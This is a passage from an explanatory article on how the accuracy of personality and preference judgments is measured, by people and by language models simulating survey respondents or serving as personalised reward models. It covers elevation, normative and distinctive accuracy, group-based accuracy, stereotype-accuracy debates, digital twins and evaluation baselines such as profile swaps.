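| Tim | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Anna | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Average person | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Tim minus average | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Anna minus average | −2 | −1 | +1 |

A correlation first subtracts each person's own mean. Tim's scores become −1.33, 0.67 and 0.67, and Anna's become −4, 0 and 4. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products gives 8. The squares add up to 2.67 for Tim and 32 for Anna, so the correlation is 8 divided by the square root of 2.67 × 32, which is 0.87. By this measure, Tim and Anna are very similar. Furr's method subtracts the item means first, and the correlation between the resulting scores, in the bottom two rows, is −1. Tim and Anna differ from the average person in exactly opposite ways, and the raw correlation was high only because both, like most people, are friendlier than they are lazy.

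The average profile does even better on the raw measure, correlating 0.92 with Tim's scores and 0.99 with Anna's. Subtracting the item means leaves it at zero on every item, so its correlation with either person's scores is undefined. A language model that imitates survey respondents could also get high raw correlations by reproducing the item means.

The three-trait example is extreme, but the problem also occurs with full questionnaires. Borkenau and Leising conclude that most of the agreement between any two raw profiles probably reflects differences between the trait means. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* reports that raw correlations between people's emotion ratings were high for every pair at every moment, so they were almost no help in telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

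But people do know something about the individuals they describe. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier studies in which the median correlation between two descriptions of the same people was at least 0.40 on each of five broad traits. Those correlations compare people on one trait at a time, so the trait means can't have inflated them.

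Allik and colleagues also show how correlations across traits relate to correlations across people. A researcher can correlate predicted with real scores across all traits for one person, or across all people for one trait. The averages of these two kinds of correlation usually differ, but they become identical if every trait and every person is first standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most of the apparent conflict between the two methods therefore comes from differences in means and spread.

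What counts as knowing the individual depends on which average researchers subtract. Allik and colleagues compared the self-descriptions of 4,115 people in four European samples with descriptions by informants who knew them well. They standardized the Czech and Estonian scores separately for younger men, older men, younger women and older women. The resulting distinctive profiles leave out whatever an informant could have guessed from the person's age and sex. Subtracting a single average for everyone would not have removed that information.

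The raw profile is still useful. It shows that Tim is more friendly than lazy, which a colleague would want to know when deciding whether to ask him for help. His distinctive profile, by contrast, ranks his laziness above his friendliness. Borkenau and Leising recommend analyzing the raw, normative and distinctive profiles separately.

### Liking people and knowing what they are like

A high normative slope could mean that someone knows what people are generally like, or just that they think well of people, because the average profile is flattering. Most people describe themselves and their acquaintances as more friendly than lazy, and in 1953 Allen Edwards found that a trait's desirability strongly predicts its average rating. A predictor who rates everybody high on desirable traits and low on undesirable ones will therefore come close to the average profile without knowing anything about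 how common the traits are.

Borkenau and Leising cite studies in which people with higher self-esteem described themselves more normatively, and people described those they liked more normatively. Descriptions of disliked people, however, tended to be fairly neutral, and they resembled each other less than descriptions of liked people did. One explanation is that people can fall short of the ideal in many more ways than they can meet it.

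Rau and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 personality judgments by about 2,200 people and showed that perceiver effects partly reflect a general tendency to see others positively or negatively. A language model that describes everyone favorably would likewise gain normative accuracy on a personality questionnaire.

But normative accuracy also seems to come partly from knowing what people are like on average, not only from flattery. Rogers (2011), in *Knowing versus liking*, had 1,027 people watch video clips and rate the personalities of the people in them. She then predicted their ratings from both the average of people's self-descriptions and separate ratings of how desirable each trait was. The two predictors were highly correlated, but each predicted the ratings independently. In a second study, 227 people in three samples sorted 24 personality statements to describe the average person.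 They were accurate on the whole, and those who were more accurate also rated other individuals more normatively. An optimist might also do well at the sorting task, since a flattering description of the average person is nearly correct, so the first study is better evidence that people use real knowledge of the average.

Tissera and colleagues separated positivity from normative accuracy in a similar way, by adding desirability ratings to the regression as a third predictor. They were repeating a study of 73 students in which people whom others generally considered attractive were seen both more positively and more accurately. Neither result held up with 547 students. Students did give more positive ratings to partners they personally found attractive. When most other people found the partner less attractive, this personal attraction also went with lower distinctive accuracy, meaning that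 students understood the partner's particular traits less well. A single agreement score could have hidden this combination of higher positivity and lower distinctive accuracy.

Even without flattery, normative accuracy has two possible sources. Tissera and colleagues point out that a predictor may rely on general knowledge of people, or may notice that this particular person is quite typical. The second is knowledge about the individual, because some people are closer to the average than others. A single prediction that matches the average profile could come from either source, but predictions for several people can reveal the second if they stay closer to the average for those who are in fact more typical.

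### Telling people to be accurate

Biesanz and Human (2010), in *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, tested whether people judge others more accurately when they try. Participants watched videos of a set of people and rated their personalities. A randomly chosen group of participants received one extra sentence asking them "to form the most accurate impression possible." The others got no particular goal. Biesanz and Human then compared the ratings with how the people in the videos described themselves.

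Participants who received the instruction gave ratings that agreed more with what was distinctive about each target, but followed the average profile less closely and, in particular, were less positive. Because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, the difference can't come from more perceptive people choosing to try harder.

Biesanz and Human had predicted this pattern from an earlier model of Kenny's, the weighted-average model. Roughly, a predictor who has no special reason to be careful fills in much of the impression from general expectations, which are mostly favorable. A predictor who tries to be accurate gives more weight to the person in the video. Suppose predictors start from the average profile and move a fraction $w$ of the way toward the target's real scores, so that

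$$y_{poi} = \bar x_i + w\,(x_{oi} - \bar x_i) = (1-w)\,\bar x_i + w\,x_{oi}$$

If trying harder raises $w$ from 0.2 to 0.3, the distinctive slope goes up by 0.1. The normative slope falls from 0.8 to 0.7 when the regression uses the target's raw scores, but stays at 1 when it uses departures from the average. The "cost" in the title therefore needn't mean that participants became worse at knowing what people are generally like. They may just have relied on that knowledge less. A fall in the normative slope from the regression on departures would be a real loss, because their ratings would be tracking the average profile less well.

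A raw profile correlation could have missed the effect of trying, because the rise in distinctive agreement and the fall in normative agreement could have canceled out. Whether the extra effort reduces total error also depends on how good the cues are. Gage's judges did worse when they tried to describe strangers as individuals.

Getting to know someone produces a similar pattern. Borkenau and Leising cite a 2007 study by Biesanz and colleagues in which people who had known the target longer had higher distinctive agreement and described the target less normatively. The friendships were not randomly assigned, but liking probably doesn't explain the result, because people tend to like those they know well, and liking should have made the descriptions more normative.

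Other instructions have been less successful. In *Seeing You From Your Point of View*, Graeff (2019) asked some of 429 students to take the perspective of the people in seven videos by considering their thoughts and feelings, and gave the rest no specific instructions. Taking the targets' perspective didn't improve distinctive accuracy. Students who said they had tried to do this, or had managed to, rated the targets more positively, but they may have found it easier to take the perspective of people they already liked.

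## Accuracy that comes from group membership

People of the same age, religion or politics often differ from the average in partly similar ways. Knowing only that someone is 25 can therefore sometimes make it possible to predict their judgments more accurately than by using the item mean.

A predictor may succeed at predicting how one person's judgments differ from the average. Group-based accuracy is the part of that success that comes from the average of a group the person belongs to. It differs from both meanings of "stereotype accuracy". Cronbach's use of the phrase concerns the average of everyone in the table, while later psychologists use it for the accuracy of beliefs about social groups, such as what share of women or Republicans hold some opinion.

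### Splitting a person's departure from the average

Write $\bar x_{gi}$ for the average rating that members of group $g$ give item $i$. The departure of person $o$ from the item mean is then the group's departure plus the person's departure from the group:

$$x_{oi} - \bar x_i = (\bar x_{gi} - \bar x_i) + (x_{oi} - \bar x_{gi})$$

Suppose six people each give the same jokey AI response a score out of ten. Priya, Sam and Leo are under 40, and Ruth, Carl and Joan are over 40. The item mean is 6, the younger group's average is 7 and the older group's is 5.

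| | Rating | Departure from item mean | Group's part | Person's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 9 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Sam | 7 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Leo | 5 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Ruth | 7 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Carl | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Joan | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Predicting 6 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 3.67. Predicting 7 for the younger people and 5 for the older ones lowers it to 2.67, so knowing the age groups removes 27% of the error. Statisticians call this share eta-squared ($\eta^2$), the part of the variation in answers that lies between groups.

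Group averages improve the predictions on average, but make them worse for two of the six people. Leo dislikes the joke more than most young people do, so his group's average is two points away from his rating, while the item mean is only one point away. The group average is also less accurate than the item mean for Ruth.

Exaggerating the difference between the groups quickly cancels the benefit. If $B$ is the variance between groups, $W$ the variance within them, and the predictor multiplies every real group departure by $c$, then

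$$\text{error} = W + (c-1)^2 B$$

The error is smallest at $c = 1$, where the predictor uses each group's true average. At $c = 2$, where it predicts 8 for the young and 4 for the old, the error is 3.67, the same as when it ignores age. Above $c = 2$, where it more than doubles the real differences between groups, the error is larger than when it ignores age.

In the social accuracy model, distinctive accuracy includes both the group's part of the departure and the individual's. A predictor who knew only the two group averages would have a distinctive slope of 0.27 on these six ratings. Subtracting the group's average instead of the overall average, as Allik and colleagues did for age and sex, removes the group's part.

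### Why a real group difference may say little about one member

Most groups differ from each other much less, relative to the variation within them, than the two in this example. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, to check how well political views predict confidence in banks. Across seven categories from very liberal to very conservative, the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges from 13% to 24%. The difference is real, but in all seven categories the best guess about a particular person is that they don't have a great deal of confidence.

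Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in these answers. Predicting each person's answer from the exact average for their political category would reduce the typical error by less than 1%. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in views on gender roles, where the same method would reduce the typical error by about 5%.

A belief about a group can therefore be correct and still be nearly useless for predicting a member. Psychologists have studied whether such beliefs are correct much more than whether they help in judging individuals.

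### Are beliefs about groups correct?

Charles Judd and Bernadette Park distinguished three ways in which a belief about a group can be wrong. Stereotypic inaccuracy is exaggerating or understating how well the group fits its stereotype, for example by thinking engineers are more analytical and less artistic than they are. Valence inaccuracy is overestimating the group's good qualities and underestimating its bad ones, or the reverse. Dispersion inaccuracy is misjudging how much the group's members differ from one another, as when someone knows how analytical the average engineer is but wrongly thinks that engineers are all alike.

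Checking people's beliefs about how much a group's members vary requires data on individual members. Judd, Ryan and Park (1991), in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, compared people's estimates of a group's variability with how much the self-ratings of randomly chosen members varied. These beliefs are worth checking partly because people tend to see members of another group as less diverse and more stereotypic than those members see themselves, a tendency that Judd (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, calls the out-group homogeneity effect.

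Language models can make these mistakes too. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and inaccurately stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers had suspected that the models showed valence inaccuracy by attributing more moral concern to Western societies than to others.

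Jussim thinks people's beliefs about groups are more accurate than their reputation suggests. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, he summarizes over 50 studies. In a typical study, students might estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, and the researchers would correlate the estimates with census figures. Nearly all the correlations exceed 0.50 when researchers first average many people's estimates, and about half do when they use a single person's. Fewer than 5% of all effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim accepts two exceptions. Beliefs about national character often fail to match personality questionnaire results, and Americans generally exaggerate the real differences between Democrats and Republicans.

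These correlations are good evidence that people know something about groups, but they make the beliefs look more accurate than they are, for two reasons. Averaging cancels out individuals' errors, so the averaged estimate is usually better than the one a given person would use. Correlations also don't penalize exaggeration. Jussim concedes that political beliefs are exaggerated, and exaggeration is what makes group averages harmful when applied to individuals.

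Bian and Cimpian (2017) object in *Are stereotypes accurate?* that Jussim's evidence concerns the wrong kind of belief. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", from generic ones, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept the second statement although hardly any mosquitoes carry the virus, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Generic beliefs therefore depend only loosely on frequencies. But people who hear an unfamiliar generic statement tend to assume it is true of more than 90% of the category.

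Bian and Cimpian also argue that people mostly use generic beliefs when they judge an individual. They cite a 2012 experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, who asked people what they would expect of an unfamiliar member of a category. Generic and statistical beliefs both predicted the answers, but the effect of generic beliefs was 53% larger. Hammond and Cimpian (2017), in *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes*, report that generic beliefs about groups also predict social judgments better than statistical ones.

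Jussim replied that his critics had ignored the data and had never measured how many stereotypes are generic. He argued that they had described a process that ought to cause errors and then assumed that the errors occurred. Someone can agree that "Alaska is cold" without believing that every day there is freezing. People's estimates about groups are also related to the real figures, which they wouldn't be if people had no statistical knowledge of groups.

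The reply is convincing about what people know but less so about what they use, because someone can estimate a percentage well when asked and still rely on a cruder belief when meeting a member of the group. However, the experiments on generic beliefs measured what people expect of individuals, not whether those expectations were right.

Evidence on that last point is thin. Jussim counts only a handful of studies that tested whether relying on a stereotype makes judgments of individuals more accurate. They typically found that it does, but he considers them too few for a general conclusion. Brodt and Ross, for instance, asked students to predict the behavior and preferences of people living in student houses with a "hippie" or "preppy" reputation. The predictions were right more often when they fitted the reputation. Stern and colleagues found a more mixed result for judgments about gay men.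 Conservatives, who were readier to apply their stereotypes, were more accurate about men who fitted them, and liberals were more accurate about men who didn't. Leo and Ruth are the second sort of case. (Whether it is fair to judge people this way is a separate question from whether it is accurate.)

Jussim also reports that people mostly stop relying on stereotypes when they have clear and relevant information about the individual. A personalised model should do the same. Researchers can test this by giving a language model a person's demographics, and then much more information about that person.

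### Digital twins with and without the personal details

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives extensive information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They put all those answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies, and the twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article.

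Peng and colleagues compared these full personas with versions of the model that had less information. One version received only 14 demographic facts, including age, sex, race, religion, income and political party. Another received nothing about the person, and a final benchmark picked answers at random without a model. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. They computed the correlation across people for each outcome, then averaged it over outcomes.

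| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers, including the demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers get. The model without any personal information already achieves 88% of that improvement. Adding demographics raises accuracy by 0.012, and adding all the remaining answers raises it by another 0.002, which was not a statistically significant difference.

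Personal details appear more useful when measured by correlation. With no information about the person, the correlation is 0.080, which is above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Demographics raise it to 0.145 and the other answers to 0.197, so this information helps the model tell people apart a little.

Accuracy and correlation can disagree because they are sensitive to different errors. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who answer 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both and is one point off each time. A full twin that predicts 3 and 5 is also one point off each time, but it correctly predicts who answers higher. In Cronbach's terms, the full twin removes the demographic model's error about the difference between the two people but adds an elevation error of the same size.

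Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study of digital twins reported much higher correlations, but that study correlated each person's answers with the twin's across questions. That method gives credit for predicting the average answer to each question, as the raw correlation between Tim and Anna did.

They conclude that twins rely heavily on demographic tendencies instead of modeling the individual. They cite the nearly equal accuracies and the distances between the sets of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were an average distance of 0.132 from the demographic versions' answers, 0.175 from the answers of versions with no information, and 0.252 from the real people's answers.

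The distances are weaker evidence than they look. Any cautious predictor will be closer to the group average than to the real answers, because real answers vary more. In the six-person example, a predictor that added a third of each person's own part to the group averages would be, on average, 0.44 points from the group averages and 0.89 points from the real ratings, even though it used information about individuals. The twins were cautious in this sense, since their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

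The 500 answers may also have contained little relevant to the new questions. Peng and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that, unlike the twins, learned from other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people to learn from and the full personas as input, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So part of the twins' weakness comes from the data they received. A later reanalysis of the study examines how much of the remaining difference between people was stable enough to predict.

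### Models that exaggerate the differences between groups

Peng and colleagues had no direct measure of how large the group differences should have been. Chen and colleagues got one from large surveys of real people, which they compared with language models' answers. They gave four models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Meta's Llama) a demographic profile and asked how a person with that profile would answer. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

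The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. It was built from half of the survey respondents and tested on the other half. On the American questions, the best model was right 58.9% of the time, the same as the table, while a logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the overall pattern.

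The comparison favors the table in one respect, because the table was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions it was tested on, and the models didn't have those answers. No such table exists for a new question. But the result means that a model's accuracy on individuals is evidence of insight into them only if it beats a simple count of what similar people said.

The second failure is that the models exaggerate the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For gender roles the figures are about 10% and 60–69%. The larger Claude model exaggerated more than the smaller one.

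Part of this contrast comes from how the models answer. Suppose a model knew the true averages in the jokey-response example and answered 7 for every younger person and 5 for every older one. Age would explain all of the variation in its answers, compared with 27% in the real ratings, even though the gap between the groups would be right. Its only mistake would be leaving out the variation within each group, which is a case of Judd and Park's dispersion inaccuracy. But the models' exaggeration persisted when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, which suggests that the single-answer format isn't the whole cause.

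When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. In one extreme case, a question about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points and simulated ones by 74. The model also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The error formula implies that a predictor with group averages this exaggerated would often do better by predicting the item mean for everyone.

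Researchers often describe the opposite problem, that language models flatten groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models against 3,200 participants with 16 demographic identities and concluded that models both misportray and flatten these groups. Flattening can mean making a group's members too alike, which is compatible with exaggerating the differences between groups, and both raise the share of variation that group membership explains. It can also mean making the groups too similar to one another, which would lower that share.

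Whether a model exaggerates also depends on which groups it is asked about. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with data from a large American survey panel. It measured the share of a group that would have to change their answers for the group's answers to match those of the whole population. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

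| | Real people | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

The model nearly doubled the differences by gender and party but got the size of the larger differences, by race and religion, about right. (The size can be right even if the model moves the answers in the wrong direction.)

Real people belong to several groups at once, and the models simulated these combinations badly. Among real respondents, the opinions of a combined group such as Black Republicans can be approximated by adding the departure for Black Americans to the departure for Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models combine attributes in this way by looking at the models' errors. A model makes characteristic errors when simulating Black respondents and others when simulating Republicans, so a model that used both attributes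 should make both sets of errors for Black Republicans. Instead, in 75–82% of cases, the errors for the combined group matched those for one attribute alone better than those for both together. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%; simulations suggested it would be about 40% for a model that combined both attributes and 84% for a model that used only one. Telling the models to consider both attributes didn't help, and the attribute they kept was the one that mattered more to real people only slightly more often than chance.

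At the other extreme, a model may hardly react to demographics. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a simulated respondent's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of the size of their error, and not reliably toward the new group's real opinions. Race had the weakest effect in that study, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that models tend to drop race when a profile includes another attribute. A developer therefore has to measure a model's group differences against those of real people before deciding whether to shrink them.

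### When the model knows who is judging

Prompting tests what a model has already learned about groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on people's judgments to see whether it could learn how demographics relate to them. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. The model was Llama 3 8B with the same kind of output layer that developers use in reward models.

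Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary annotator ID, or both. When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. This makes sense, because a model that has learned someone's own pattern of ratings has already learned whatever part of it the person shares with a group.

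When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on new annotators, whose ratings it had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone, even though demographics should be most useful for such people.

They traced the earlier gain to people with unusual profiles. In the data on how intimate a message seems, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. His demographic description is therefore enough to identify him. The model improved mainly for annotators with unique profiles and did not improve consistently for those with common ones. A developer who saw only the test on annotators from the training data would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned something about groups.

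Orlikowski and colleagues cite a partly conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotator IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone. They suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflict. The choice of attributes could also matter, because the four that Orlikowski and colleagues used left out religion and politics, which were among the 14 facts that helped Peng's twins tell new people apart. The texts being rated probably matter as well, since earlier research found the strongest effects when a text concerned the annotator's own group, such as when LGBTQ annotators rated homophobic comments. Few requests to AI assistants are like that, and whether demographics help an assistant give its users responses they prefer would have to be tested with those users.

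## Measuring the components in a reward model

To find out which kinds of accuracy a reward model has, it helps to write down everything that goes into the ratings it predicts. Let $x_{oi}$ be the rating that person $o$, who belongs to group $g$, gives response $i$ on one occasion. Then

$$x_{oi} = \mu + e_o + m_i + \gamma_{gi} + \delta_{oi} + \varepsilon_{oi}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $e_o$ is the person's elevation, and $m_i$ is how far the response's item mean lies above or below the grand mean. The group deviation $\gamma_{gi}$ is the group's particular reaction to this response. It excludes any tendency of the group to rate everything high, because its members' elevations already include that. The individual deviation $\delta_{oi}$ is how the person's reaction differs from the group's, and the noise $\varepsilon_{oi}$ is the part that would change if the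 person rated the response again. Cronbach's identity has the same first three terms and a remainder, which this equation divides into group deviation, individual deviation and noise.

Statisticians use generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much each term in such an equation varies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to evaluations scored by language models, where some of the unwanted variation comes from the scorer. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated overall score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Comparisons between a personalised predictor and a pooled one should therefore use the same language model for both. Otherwise the difference could come entirely from the models rather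 than from personal information.

### Why elevation cancels

Suppose Nadia rates two responses to the same prompt, giving 7 to response $a$ and 8 to response $b$. We can use these invented numbers to illustrate what went into her ratings.

| | Response a | Response b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Nadia's elevation | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Item mean deviation | +1 | −1 | +2 |
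| Group deviation | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Individual deviation | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Noise | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Rating** | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The grand mean and Nadia's elevation are the same for both responses, so they drop out of the difference:

$$x_{oa} - x_{ob} = (m_a - m_b) + (\gamma_{ga} - \gamma_{gb}) + (\delta_{oa} - \delta_{ob}) + (\varepsilon_{oa} - \varepsilon_{ob})$$

Pairwise accuracy therefore depends only on the average, group and individual parts, plus noise that no model can predict. The average person prefers $a$ by two points, and Nadia's group likes the two responses equally. Nadia prefers $b$ by two points, but noise shrinks the gap to one. On a day when noise favored $a$ by more than two points, she would choose $a$.

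Anything else the two responses share also cancels, such as Nadia's boredom with the topic. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed the PRISM data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, comparing only responses that the same person had rated in the same conversation. This still left a lot of variation to explain, because the median gap between the highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points on a scale from 1 to 100.

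Elevation matters when a model is scored on how closely it predicts ratings. A model that learns only that Nadia tends to give high ratings will predict her ratings more closely, but it won't predict her choices any better. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose numerical ratings partly because they record how strongly someone prefers a response, but they acknowledge that ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are. The choice of accuracy measure can also change whether personal information appears to help. When Chen and colleagues estimated how much each participant valued features such as length, the squared error of the predicted ratings fell, but the predicted order of the responses didn't detectably improve.

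### What an accuracy of 80% can mean

Suppose three quarters of people ($a$-types) choose response $a$ over response $b$ 90% of the time, and the rest ($b$-types) choose it 10% of the time. A model that has learned only the average predicts $a$ for everyone and is right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time.

The same people can also be divided into two groups. Group 1 contains 80% of them, and 90% of its members are $a$-types, compared with 15% in group 2. Members of group 1 then choose $a$ 82% of the time, and members of group 2 choose it 22% of the time. The best prediction from group membership is $a$ for group 1 and $b$ for group 2, which is right 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 81.2% of the time. Knowing each person's own type raises the accuracy to 90%, and nothing can raise it further because the remaining errors come from noise.

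A model with an accuracy of 80% may have learned nothing about individuals. It could reach that figure by recognizing the group of 89% of users and predicting $a$ for the others. A second model could also reach 80% by recognizing the type of a random half of users and predicting $a$ for the other half. It would be right 90% of the time for the first half and 70% of the time for the second. The second model would be much more promising for a developer who wants to adapt an assistant to each user.

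In this example, people's agreement with themselves is too low to be the upper limit on a model's accuracy. An $a$-type chooses $a$ twice with probability 0.81 and $b$ twice with probability 0.01, so the two choices agree 82% of the time, as do those of $b$-types. The best possible accuracy is 90%, which a model reaches by always predicting the person's usual choice. The person's own earlier choice is a worse predictor because it is a slip one time in ten. Predicting the majority of three earlier choices would already be right 87.8% of the time.

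More generally, if someone makes their usual choice with probability $q$, their two choices agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while the best possible accuracy is $q$. If $q$ varies across people and pairs, the best possible accuracy lies between the observed agreement rate and the value of $q$ found by solving the formula for that rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If they had forgotten their first choices, the best possible accuracy would be between 68% and 80%.

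### The comparisons an evaluation needs

The simplest baseline for a personalised model is the item means, or a pooled model when there are no item means. The difference in accuracy between a personalised model and a pooled one measures what all the personal information adds, whether about the user's group or the user alone. Researchers often leave this comparison out. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models to stand in for people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate the item means alone would have been.

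Measuring the gain from personalisation also requires a good pooled model for comparison. Chen and colleagues' simple pooled baseline ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information they tried raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. If they had added personal information and flexibility together, they might have credited the whole gain to personalisation.

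A group baseline predicts each person's choice from the average of their group. Its gain in accuracy over the pooled baseline is the value of group membership, which is 11.2 points in the example. A personalised model that beats a well-fitted group baseline built on the same pooled model must have some individual information. A model that scores below the group baseline may still have some, as the 80% model does, because it recognizes half the users' types.

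Researchers can settle such cases by giving the same model another user's profile. The next table shows the accuracies for the invented population. The pooled baseline is 70%.

| Profile the model receives | Model that uses only the group | Model that uses the person's type |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 81.2% | 90% |
| Another member of the same group | 81.2% | 74.4% |
| A random user's | 62% | 60% |

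Swapping profiles within a group does not change the accuracy of the model that uses only the group, but lowers the other model's by 15.6 points. The swap also distinguishes the two models that scored 80%, since the one that recognizes groups stays at 80% and the one that recognizes half the types falls to 72.2%.

However, the size of the drop overstates the value of the correct profile, because a wrong profile pushes the model toward wrong predictions as well as withholding information. With a random user's profile, the model that uses types loses 30 points, although knowing the types adds only 20 points over the pooled baseline.

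In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found the same exaggeration in a real model, which sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. This task isn't preference prediction, but the logic of the swap is the same.

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% |
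| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The model seems to score 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's, but it scores 2.3 points higher than a model that had learned to work without histories. Most of the drop when a random user's history was swapped in probably came from the change of topic. When the model received only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 86% as large.

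Removing the history only at test time also overstated its value, at 4.8 points, presumably because the model had come to rely on it. Adding personal information that a model has never learned to use understates its value. Ma and colleagues leave the user's profile out of the input by default in *Personalized RewardBench* because raw profiles made ordinary reward models less accurate. A fair comparison requires training one model with personal information and another without it.

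Researchers also need to test on new users. In the news task, the model did 3.2 points better with a user's own history than with a similar user's for people in the training data, but only 0.65 points better for new people (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). A model may use a familiar history mainly to identify the user, much as Orlikowski's model could use an unusual demographic profile. Romanova and colleagues also trained a version that paired each user with another person's history and kept that pairing fixed. It reached 78.9%, almost as high as the model trained on the right histories, though they point out that it might also have learned something useful from the content of the wrong ones.

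Swaps can also show how much of an effect comes from merely having a profile in the prompt. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator with no access to the user's profile preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8% when the evaluator saw the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so the other 43% occurred even with a profile that didn't fit. A series of increasingly similar replacements is more informative than a single swap. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes whole-profile swaps, replacement records from random users, and replacement records that match the original in content and relevance.

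When many people have judged the same items, researchers can swap the finished predictions between people instead of swapping the profiles. This leaves the average and spread of the predictions for each item unchanged, so a difference in topic can't explain a drop in accuracy. Ahn and colleagues did this with the digital twins from Peng's study. The squared correlation between predicted and actual departures from the item mean was 4.44% when each prediction was matched to the right person, and at most 0.036% in 10,000 random reassignments. The twins' predictions therefore contained some information about the people they imitated, though not much.

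The last comparison is with the person's own repeated answers, which show how consistent the person is. In the invented population, the model that uses only group membership scores 81.2%, while people agree with themselves 82% of the time. A report that the model had nearly matched human consistency would be correct but easy to misread, because the model makes the same predictions for everyone in a group.

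### Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong

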